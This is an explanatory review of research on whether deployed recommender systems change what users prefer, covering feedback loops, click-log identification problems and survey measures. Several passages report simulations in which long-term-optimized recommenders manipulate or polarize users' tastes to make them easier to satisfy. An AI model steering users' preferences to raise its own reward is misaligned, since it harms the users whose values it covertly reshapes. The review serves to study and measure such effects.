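# Measuring Whether Deployed Recommender Systems Change What Users Prefer

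## Recommenders, preferences and what would count as changing them

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user of a service. These services hold far more items than anyone could look through, and the recommender determines which few each person sees. The service records what people play, skip, save or buy, and the recommender uses those records to choose what to show them next. What people do on the service depends on both what they want and what they are shown, and over time the recommendations may change their preferences.

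Suppose a listener joins a music streaming service in January and plays jazz about one time in fifty. By December, jazz makes up a third of her listening. The recommender probably contributed, but it could have done so in several different ways, only some of which involve a change in her taste.

### How a ranked feed works

The social network X publishes code for its "For You" feed, and X (2026) sets out the steps in the accompanying notes. The system first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from the rest of the network that a search model matches to the user's past activity. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked authors. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking it, replying, lingering on it, blocking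 the author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. It then adds the user's response to the record of past activity, which it uses to make its next predictions.

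Outsiders can learn less from this code than they might expect. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, pointed out that earlier versions contained an explicit preference for Elon Musk's posts, but a trained model now selects what appears. Researchers have to record the feed itself to find out what it shows people.

Music services run the same cycle. Spotify says it builds a "taste profile" from a user's searches, plays, skips and saves, and combines it with their language, age, rough location and followed accounts. The same actions also help train the engine for everyone else, according to Spotify's *Humans + Machines*. A taste profile is an example of recommender state, which is whatever the system stores about a user and uses for later rankings. Despite its name, the profile is a record of behaviour and of inferences drawn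 from it.

The state can change while the listener's taste stays the same, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a service gives a weight of 1 to playing a track to the end, 5 to saving it and −1 to skipping it. For our listener, it predicts probabilities of 0.40, 0.04 and 0.50 for one jazz track, which scores 0.40 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0.10. A pop track with probabilities of 0.55, 0.01 and 0.40 scores 0.20 and ranks above it. She then saves two other jazz tracks, and the service raises its estimate that she will save this one from 0.04 to 0.08. The jazz track now scores 0.30 and moves to the top, though she may like jazz exactly as much as before.

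### What would count as a change

Exposure is what a user is shown, not what she clicks or plays. A preference, or taste, is how she would choose or rate items from a fixed set, regardless of what the feed offers. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, separate exposure from preference in a simple model. A list of numbers *u* describes the user's preferences at a given moment, a list *x* describes an item on the same dimensions, and the item's value to the user is the dot product *u*·*x*. The recommender supplies a slate of items and the user picks from it, so her picks can change because the slate changed or because *u* did.

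A researcher could play our listener the same forty tracks in January and in December, each from start to finish, and ask her to rate them. If the ratings match, her taste has not changed, however much her listening has. She may have had a latent preference for jazz, which is one that existed before exposure gave her a chance to act on it. If her jazz ratings have risen, her taste has changed, and the researcher can then ask why.

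An induced preference change is a change in preference that would not have happened under a different ranking, so whether one has occurred depends on the alternative used for comparison. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compare against a recommender that picks at random, and call the drift of tastes under it "natural". Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list other candidates: a feed in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. The same listener's taste could count as changed relative to one of these and unchanged relative to another, so a claim that a recommender changed someone's taste is incomplete without a stated alternative.

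### Seven explanations for one listener's jazz

Her December listening could have come about in any of these ways, or in several at once:

1. The service offered her more jazz.
2. The system got better at picking jazz for her.
3. She followed jazz musicians and labels, whose releases now keep arriving.
4. She played and saved jazz partly in order to train the feed.
5. She learned what jazz is like.
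6. Her taste itself changed.
7. Something outside the platform changed, such as a new partner who plays the saxophone.

A listener can play more jazz because the recommender offers her more of it, without any change in how she chooses. If she accepts one jazz recommendation in five, she plays two a week when offered ten and ten a week when offered fifty.

Better selection is harder to spot because it also raises her acceptance rate. Perhaps she would always have enjoyed piano trios, but the service spent the spring recommending big bands. Work at Spotify suggests how much selection can affect listening. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, observed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with, and built a recommender that also accounts for predicted long-term listening. In one test against the existing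 system, listening time from recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. This large effect on behaviour leaves open whether those listeners came to like new kinds of show or were finally offered shows they would have liked anyway.

The accounts she follows shape her later feeds under any ranking. If the service changed its ranking in December, she would still follow the jazz labels, and their releases would still reach her. Someone who saw her keep playing jazz after the switch could easily take this for a lasting change in taste.

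Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people train their feeds. They built a music player and recruited 750 participants. They told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study would use their behaviour to learn about people's music preferences. Before a second listening session, they gave each participant, at random, one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns. Those told that it learns mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learns mainly from listening time. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, differences in taste cannot account for the gap. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported using such tactics on their own platforms, and some said they ignore content they like for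 fear of getting too much of it. Our listener's saves may therefore overstate her liking for jazz, and her earlier silence may have understated it.

Learning what jazz is like is the closest to a change of taste, and the two can't always be separated. Someone who has never heard a piano trio may skip one in a list, then choose it once she knows how it sounds. Her choices from a fixed list of titles have changed, so her preference has changed by the definition above, but what she wants from music may not have. Playing every track in full before asking for ratings removes part of this effect, because even in January the listener then knows what she is judging. Some of the effect remains, because learning to follow improvisation takes more than one hearing.

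The saxophonist is a different kind of rival explanation. He may have changed her taste quite thoroughly, and the ratings would show it, but the change would have happened under any ranking, so the recommender did not induce it.

These processes also affect one another. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe a loop in which engagement affects what the system shows, what it shows affects what people think, and what they think affects their engagement. The algorithm sets only the first link. They judged that each link probably exists in some form, often weakly, but found no research that had measured all three consistently enough to establish the whole loop on a real platform. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*,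 note that when a system keeps retraining on its users, it becomes hard to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Click records alone seldom distinguish these cases, because a user whose tastes are fixed can produce the same clicks as one whose tastes are changing if the two are shown different items.

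### Change and manipulation

Even if the ratings did rise, and would not have risen under another ranking, it does not follow that anyone or anything manipulated her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reject an earlier proposal to count any significant change in preference as manipulation, because people change without being manipulated and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. They examine four further ingredients of manipulation. A system has an incentive when influencing the user would raise the reward it receives in training, though it may never act on that incentive. Intent, in their sense, requires that the system can be understood as planning around the effects of its behaviour; it implies nothing about consciousness. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of the influence. Harm is the hardest to define, because people disagree about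 which changes are bad.

Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points to guilt trips as a difficult case, because they can work on people who see what is happening. Ashton and Franklin also hold that people can be manipulated while aware of it, and they emphasise permission instead. People have preferences about their own preferences; one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them. A listener who had asked the service to teach her to like jazz would have got what she wanted, while another with identical ratings might resent the change.

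Calling the influence manipulation therefore requires a claim about what the system was aiming at or whether it bypassed her judgment, and ratings from January and December don't show either.

### Why the question matters

Recommenders infer what people value from what they engage with. If the rankings also change what people value, high engagement no longer shows that a service met the preferences users came with. The usual training target is an immediate response such as a click, but developers increasingly optimize for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Pinterest, defines the ideal objective as a sum of future rewards, each equal to 1 if the user returns within a set time and 0 if not. Returns are rare and slow to observe, so the method trains on earlier signals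 such as saves and deeper browsing. Pinterest has deployed it in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. The ideal objective counts a return as 1 even if the user came back because the service changed their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that this gives systems trained for the long term an incentive to shift preferences towards those that are easier to satisfy, for instance because the platform has more content to match them. Simulations support this argument. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a standard trial-and-error learner on simulated readers of political content, and it consistently learned to polarize them early so that later recommendations would succeed more often. Training a system to aim only at the next click does not reliably prevent polarization.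 In the model in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed can still polarize users if it relies heavily on what has worked so far. But in all this work the researchers chose how simulated tastes respond to recommendations, so the results show what a learner may do if real tastes respond the same way, not how much they do. In 2022 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable influence in practice had yet to be measured.

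### Reading an experiment

The most direct way to test for an induced change is random assignment. Suppose the service randomly assigns half of 20,000 new subscribers to its usual ranking and half to one with less jazz. Before the experiment, the two groups will be alike on average, in latent preferences and in traits such as playing the saxophone, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the ranking is the cause. But random assignment doesn't show how the ranking caused the difference. A difference in jazz plays could come from more offers of jazz, better picks or longer follow lists. Testing for a change in taste requires an outcome such as ratings of the same tracks.

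People do not always take the treatment they are assigned. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 subscribers assigned to the low-jazz ranking switch the ranked feed off and pick their own music. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, since people who switch off a feed with little jazz may be the ones who like jazz. The intention-to-treat effect avoids this by comparing everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, including those who opted out. It measures the effect of assigning the ranking, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. If average jazz ratings differ by 3 points between the full groups, and the assignment made no difference to the 40% who opted out, the effect on the remaining 60% is 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points.

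Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the difference between group averages by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people vary, and report the effect in SDs. If jazz ratings run from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20, a difference of 3 points is 0.15 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an increase of that size would move a listener from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Reporting effects in SDs allows a rough comparison between an effect on jazz ratings and one on feelings about a political party, but the result depends on who took part. Among listeners with more similar tastes and an SD of 10, the same 3 points would be 0.3 SD. The effect is also an average, so a 3-point difference could mean that every listener moved by 3 points, or that one in twenty moved by 60 and the rest didn't move.

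## Why click records fit both changed and unchanged tastes

Services rarely have a listener's ratings of the same tracks from both January and December. They have logs of what people clicked, played or skipped and, on some services, what the recommender offered them.

### The feedback loop in symbols

Write *u*ₜ for a user's taste at time *t*, *s*ₜ for the slate of items the service shows her, and *x*ₜ for the item she picks. The loop then has three parts:

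- Choice: *x*ₜ depends on *u*ₜ and *s*ₜ.
- Ranking: *s*ₜ₊₁ depends on all the slates and picks up to time *t*.
- Taste: *u*ₜ₊₁ depends on *u*ₜ, on events outside the platform, and perhaps on *s*ₜ and *x*ₜ.

The service records slates and picks, but not taste, so an analyst has to use data that the ranking has already shaped to work out whether past exposure affects taste.

The ranking alone can make people's tastes seem to converge. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives the example of two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the recommender offers both dramas first. Both rate the dramas highly, so the system keeps offering dramas and gathers little evidence about anything else. In the logs, both viewers then look like drama fans, though neither's taste has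 changed. The usual way of estimating preferences treats ratings from different times as independent, and Krauth and colleagues argue that this gives biased estimates unless the recommendations were completely random. They propose reweighting the data during training, which improved predictions in simulations. But their model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it cannot be used to test whether they changed.

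### Two histories with the same clicks

Suppose a user clicks 60% of the items she sees from genre A and 20% of those from genre B. Her feed starts out evenly split. In one history the service then moves the feed to 80% A while her taste stays the same. In the other the feed stays even, but she goes off genre B and clicks only 5% of it. For every 1,000 items shown, the counts are:

| | A shown | B shown | A clicks | B clicks | A's share of clicks |
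|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Feed changes, taste fixed | 800 | 200 | 480 | 40 | 12/13, or 92% |
| Taste changes, feed fixed | 500 | 500 | 300 | 25 | 12/13, or 92% |

An analyst who knows only how the user's clicks divide between the genres sees the same rise from 75% to 92% in both histories. Exposure records distinguish the two histories, because dividing clicks by items shown gives a click rate for each genre. The rates are still 60% and 20% if only the feed changed, but the rate for B has dropped to 5% if the user's taste changed.

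Good exposure records are hard to get, even inside a company. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined six months of a mobile news app's logs, covering 17,512 clicks and 95,143 recommended items. When a reader had a recommendation list for the day, only 11.29% of clicks were on an article in that list, barely more than the 9.13% predicted by a baseline built from the same day's pool of articles. Many clicks came through other routes, such as headline modules, category tabs and notifications. The logs did not show whether a listed article had appeared on the reader's screen, or whether the list came before or after the click. The app also kept only the current version of each reader's stated interests, so Park could not trace how those had changed. Nobody can use records like these to calculate the click rates that separate the two histories.

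### When better selection looks like a new taste

Even complete exposure records can't show whether a user's tastes changed once the system learns which items within a genre suit the user. Suppose genre A is jazz, and a listener clicks 90% of piano trios and 30% of big bands. While the feed mixes them evenly, she clicks 60% of the jazz it offers. When the system learns to offer only trios, her click rate for jazz rises to 90%, though she would still make the same choices from any fixed list.

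Selection can lower a click rate too. Say she clicks 35% of the tracks by a few B artists she likes and 5% of other B tracks, so she clicks 20% of an even mix. If she has already played the tracks by the artists she likes and the service filters out what she has played, her rate for B drops to 5%. With 500 B items shown and 25 clicked, her exposure records now match those of a listener who has come to like the genre less.

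An analyst could use narrower genres, but the same problem arises within each one unless the listener finds its items interchangeable. The descriptions of the items may also come from the behaviour the analyst is trying to explain. The model in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, learns the characteristics of titles from viewers' choices. If many viewers' tastes shifted together, part of the shift could appear in such a model as a change in the titles' characteristics.

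Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, ran into this problem in a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each viewer once one such video had appeared in their feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, those assigned to the boost used the app 14.75% more during those hours than the control group. Eight weeks after the campaign, the difference was still 3.6%. These effects are very large for at most one boosted video per person. Luo and colleagues attribute them to the recommender, which learned from viewers' responses and then changed the rest of their feeds. For example, games, anime and sports took up a larger share of recommendations for weeks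 afterwards.

To separate the system's behaviour from the viewers', they used an identity:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate, which is the fraction of recommended videos that people play, rose in almost every category during the campaign and in the eight weeks after it. The celebrities may have worked as advertisements and changed what viewers wanted. Luo and colleagues favour another explanation, that the campaign revealed demand the system had underestimated and the system then chose videos that suited people better. The breadth and persistence of the changes make this plausible. But a conversion rate is an average over whichever videos the system picked, so it would rise under either explanation. The experiment therefore does not show whether the viewers changed as well as the system.

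### Different people can look like changing people

The examples so far assume that the analyst knows a listener's initial click rates. But each person's record is often short, so analysts pool data from many people and can then mistake lasting differences between them for changes in taste.

Suppose a service always offers a choice between one A track and one B track. In one town, nobody's taste changes: each person has a fixed probability of picking A, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In another town, everyone starts with a one-half probability of picking A, and each pick makes the same choice more likely next time. After *n* picks, *k* of them from A, the probability of picking A next is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). In either town, someone who picks A first has a two-thirds chance of picking it again, and one person in five picks A four times running. Every sequence of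 picks, whatever its length, is equally likely in both towns, so no amount of data on these choices could tell them apart, even with an unvarying feed and complete exposure records. To separate them, a researcher needs something that alters people's early picks for reasons unrelated to their tastes, such as random assignment. Economists have worked on this problem in purchase histories since James Heckman's papers of the 1980s, usually with models that let tastes differ between people.

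The average taste on a service can also change because people leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026), an analysis of about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, reports that listeners who left had tended to click further down the recommendation list, a sign of niche tastes. If such listeners leave first, the average taste of those who remain moves towards popular music without anyone's taste changing. *Stay or Stray* studies the system's bias towards popular items and does not test whether individual listeners' tastes changed.

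### Learning about items

Learning what items are like can also change what a person picks. In the model in Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, every item has a fixed value to each user, but she discovers that value only by consuming the item. The value of item *n* to user *i* is

*x*ᵢₙ = *v*ᵢₙ + β*v*ₙ

where *v*ᵢₙ is personal to her, *v*ₙ is common to everyone, and β sets how much the common part matters. Similar items tend to have similar values, so after trying one she revises her expectations of its neighbours.

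Their worked example has four items in a ring. Items 1 and 3 are next to item 0, and item 2 is opposite it. At first the user expects a value of 0 from all of them. She tries item 0 and gets 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, she now expects 0.25 from items 1 and 3 but only 0.125 from item 2, so she stays close to what she knows. If item 0 had given her −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from item 2. A user who cares only about expected value would then choose item 2. But the neighbours' values are also less uncertain, with a variance of 0.75 against 0.94 for item 2, so a user who dislikes risk enough will pick a neighbour even after the bad experience.

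Aridor and colleagues then simulated users who each picked 20 items out of 200. Without recommendations, each user's successive picks became increasingly similar, as if users' tastes were narrowing. Recommendations, which in this model supply information about the common part of each item's value, reduced the narrowing within each user's picks but made different users' picks more alike. The narrowing disappeared when the values of similar items were uncorrelated.

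In this model, a person's logged choices can narrow even when her tastes are fixed and no recommender is involved. Aridor and colleagues recommend collecting data on what users believe about items, which clicks do not reveal directly.

A ranking can affect what people learn about their tastes without changing those tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who infer what they like from their own past consumption. More experience does not always teach them more, because what they can learn depends on which goods they have consumed together. If a playlist always puts saxophone ballads next to piano trios, a listener who enjoys the playlist may not find out which of the two she likes. She could keep choosing music based on a mistaken belief that a different playlist would have corrected.

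### How exposure might move taste

Anyone who wants to attribute a change in clicks to a change in taste needs some account of how exposure changes taste, and psychology offers several. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three of them into equations. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like what they meet often. If *v*ₜ describes the item on show and γ is a number between 0 and 1, then

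*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ + γ(*v*ₜ − *u*ₜ)

With γ = 0.1, each showing moves taste a tenth of the remaining distance towards the item, so ten showings of the same item close about 65% of the original gap. Hedonic adaptation, in which satisfaction returns to a personal baseline, uses the same formula with the baseline in place of *v*ₜ, so recommendations don't affect the change in taste. In operant conditioning, taste moves towards items that turn out better than the user's recent experience and away from those that turn out worse, and it moves further the larger the difference.

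In the laboratory results that Curmei and colleagues collected, exposure sometimes raised liking and sometimes lowered it. In one experiment, each additional exposure raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, but by only 0.03 points if the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Most of these exposures were very short, so they give little idea of what γ would be over a year of listening.

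In simulations, the equations produced different patterns. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings stayed fairly constant while the content changed, whereas under operant conditioning they swung between enthusiasm and boredom. Researchers could look for these patterns in platform data, but Curmei and colleagues did not. They did find a reason to distrust engagement and variety, two common measures of a healthy feed. One simulated recommender kept pushing users' tastes further in whatever direction they had last moved. It achieved more of both than a standard recommender by changing users' tastes. A user's click history can therefore be varied even when the recommender has greatly changed their tastes.

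High engagement is also compatible with a change in users' tastes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model users who move towards content they already lean towards and reject the rest. A service can please such a user by finding out which half of the range of content she favours and then repeatedly recommending any one item from that half, because her taste moves towards it. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which her initial taste can be calculated from her reactions, but the calculation relies on the assumed rule for how taste moves. Accurate predictions don't show that tastes have stayed the same either. Lankireddy and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that wrongly treats tastes as fixed can still learn them correctly while its recommendations are changing them.

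### Estimating shifts from logs

The main attempt to recover changing tastes from logs is the method of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, which learns how taste moves from the data and so needs no equation for it. It does need an equation for how people choose. They use a standard one, the conditional logit:

probability of picking *x* ∝ (share of *x* in the slate) × exp(β *u*·*x*)

As before, *u*·*x* is the item's value to the user, and β measures how consistently she picks what she values. This β is unrelated to the one in the learning model. If a slate contains equal amounts of two items worth 1 and 0 to her, she picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% of the time when β is 2.

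The method trains a neural network on past slates and picks. For each point in a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over her next taste. The choice equation converts this into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people picked, without using any data on their true tastes.

To predict the effect of a ranking that the service has never used, Carroll and colleagues start from a user's real history and use the network to estimate her taste. They draw a slate from the new ranking, simulate her pick, add both to the history and repeat. They average many simulated futures to forecast her taste. A variant first estimates her taste when she joined, then predicts how it would have developed if the service had used the new ranking from the beginning. Both forecasts require the network to handle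 histories unlike those it was trained on. The researchers hope that real logs, which usually come from many rankings, will be varied enough for this.

The researchers name some tastes they regard as safe and penalize rankings that depart from them, without trying to say which changes of taste are good. These safe tastes include the user's initial taste and the taste she would have developed under random recommendations. Suppose the jazz a listener picks in December is worth 8 to her then but would have been worth only 2 to her in January. The gap of 6 counts against the ranking. In practice, the researchers train the recommender to maximize the sum of three values for each pick: its value to the user as she is now, as she was at the start, and as she would have been under random recommendations. They admit that their list of safe tastes is incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage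 some harmless changes.

They tested all this on simulated users, because only there could they check the estimates against true tastes. The network trained on 7,500 interaction histories of ten steps each, and its estimates of taste were almost as good as those of a benchmark that knew the true rule for how tastes moved. The researchers then compared recommenders, first giving them access to the true rule. Average scores per simulated user were:

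| Recommender | Value by current taste | Value by initial taste | Value by taste under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at next pick, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Aims at long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Aims at long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty best satisfied users' current tastes, but it did so by changing those tastes. Users would have found its picks worthless before the change. The penalty prevented most of this change and reduced engagement by about 30%.

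A real service would have only the learned model, which estimated the size of the damage less reliably. When the researchers trained the unpenalized long-term recommender inside the learned model, its true sum was 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. Judged by tastes under random recommendations, the true value was −1.83, but the estimate was 1.48, which has the wrong sign. The estimates still ranked the penalized recommender well above the unpenalized one. On this evidence, the method could help a company choose between two rankings, but it could badly understate how much a ranking had changed people's tastes.

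The simulation's conditions were also favourable. The researchers made users in some regions of taste choose more consistently, which created an incentive for the recommender to push people there. Users' tastes shifted towards ones that would make the feed they expected more satisfying, a rule borrowed from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Curmei and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether this process is relevant to recommender systems.

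Even with real data, the results would depend on the choice equation. Only the product of β and *u*·*x* enters the formula, so when a listener goes from picking the better item 73% of the time to 88%, she may value it twice as much or she may be choosing more carefully. The method resolves this ambiguity by treating β as known. Better recommendations can also look like a change of taste. If items are described only as "jazz", the equation cannot represent a switch from big bands to piano trios, so a resulting jump in the click rate from 60% to 90% will be measured as a stronger taste for jazz. Learning about items will also be measured as a change of taste, since the equation assumes that people already know what each item is worth to them.

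Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about a user's taste can imply exactly the same choices, in which case the logs cannot identify the right one. When they gave the method a wrong value of β, its estimates were robust to a moderate error but got worse with a larger one. Mistakes in the choice equation also made predictions of users' picks worse, so a company could use prediction error to improve the equation. That check works only when the competing explanations predict different picks, so it could not have told the two towns apart.

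Researchers can avoid the choice equation by predicting behaviour alone, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives up the distinction between preference and behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences relative to a baseline, suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed decision context, because their tastes can't be observed. The recent studies of the news app, the short-video platform and the music service made no such comparison. A platform could make one by occasionally offering the same items, in the same order, to people who had spent months under different rankings.

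## Asking users: survey measures of preference

Researchers can make that comparison with a questionnaire. They pick the items, show the same ones to people who have used a service under different rankings, and ask for ratings or choices. But most surveys about recommenders cover the posts a feed has just shown, the service as a whole, or politics, so the answers are less direct evidence of taste.

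### Rating a fixed set

Even with a fixed set of items, the result depends on the question. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 posts of news articles and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they "actually" wanted to read each one and how much they "ideally" wanted to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings, then ran an experiment in which they recommended an article to each of 6,488 new people. Each person received an article the models predicted they would actually want to read, one the models predicted they would ideally want to read, or a random one.

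The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal picks differed. Of those offered the actual pick, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those offered the ideal pick. Everyone then had to read the recommended article, so the later ratings included people who had chosen not to read it. On seven-point scales, the actual picks scored higher for enjoyment (4.02 against 3.52), but the ideal picks scored higher for time well spent (4.26 against 3.87) and for leaving readers better off (3.91 against 3.20). Which recommender scored higher therefore depended on whether the survey asked about enjoyment or time well spent.

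Khambatta and colleagues questioned each person in a single session, so they did not test whether tastes change. To test that, a researcher would have to show people the same items again months later, which would work better with songs than with news because news becomes outdated.

### Rating what the feed chose

Platforms mostly ask about items that the ranking has already selected, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Staff from five of them said their platforms already used such surveys. The platforms survey a random sample of users, so that the minority who like and share the most don't get extra weight. They then train models to predict everyone else's answers, though one platform reported a typical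 correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and real answers.

These surveys have the same weakness as click rates: approval can rise because the system chose better posts, with no change in taste.

Surveys are more useful for showing where engagement and stated wants diverge. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and were asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. They could answer yes,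 no or indifferent.

Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), and they rated its political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-based ranking than with a chronological one. Participants judged the algorithm's political tweets to be much angrier (0.75 SD). Across all topics, its selections made them feel angrier (0.27 SD) and also happier (0.12 SD), and its political tweets made them feel worse about the other side (0.17 SD).

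Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the difference came from dropping tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side hardly changed. A larger pool of tweets might have included civil ones from opponents that people would have welcomed.

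Because each person judged both sets in one sitting, differences between people can't explain the gap. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The chronological set is also an imperfect baseline, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The larger limitation for measuring changes in taste is that the study covers a single moment. It shows that the ranking selected political tweets people said they did not want, but not whether years of such tweets had changed what they wanted.

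*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' rankings of the values correlated positively with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts they followed (0.302 on average), but negatively with how much the algorithm boosted each value (−0.150). The negative correlation was stronger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that users reply to posts they object to and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causally, but if they are right, a feed can move away from what users care about even when users' values stay the same.

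### Satisfaction and the price of access

Questions asked after viewing can reveal regret that clicks don't show. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 post, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Answers to questions about the whole service change less when the service changes. When Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Satisfaction is also hard to use as a test for changed tastes, because a ranking that made people easier to please would raise it.

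Economists prefer to ask for a price. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their procedure was designed to reward honest answers. In its basic form, a participant states the lowest payment she would accept, and the researchers draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she is paid that offer and deactivates her account; otherwise she keeps her account. Her answer affects whether she is paid but not how much, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

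Students wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to have the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own, deactivated. Much of the money they wanted for leaving therefore seems to be compensation for being the only one absent. These figures come only from the roughly half of respondents who agreed to join a deactivation study.

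The price users put on a service can also change. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that people valued Facebook less after four weeks off it (14% less, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*). They may have lost a habit or discovered that they could manage without it. Either way, a price for the whole service does not show whether users' taste in posts has changed.

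### Parties and priorities

Political surveys come closer to the fixed-set design, because their items are the same whatever is in the feed. On a feeling thermometer, respondents rate how they feel towards a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Affective polarization is the gap in warmth between one's own party and the other, so someone who rates her own party's members at 80 and the other party's at 30 has a gap of 50.

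Researchers often combine thermometers with other questions. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, an experiment that reranked people's feeds through a browser extension, also asked how comfortable people were having friends from each party, on a scale from 1 to 7. They expressed each answer in SDs from the average and combined the four:

index = ¼ [(warmth to own party − warmth to other) + (comfort with own-party friends − comfort with other-party friends)]

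Suppose thermometer answers have an SD of 25 points. If a person warms to the other party by 10 points, or 0.4 SD, the bracketed sum falls by 0.4 and her index falls by 0.1. The index falls by the same amount if she cools towards her own party by 10 points. Both happened in this experiment, so the reduction in the index partly reflects people liking their own side less. A change in warmth may also come from a change in belief. For example, a reader who sees more moderate opponents in her feed may feel warmer towards the other party because she has changed her mind about what its supporters are like.

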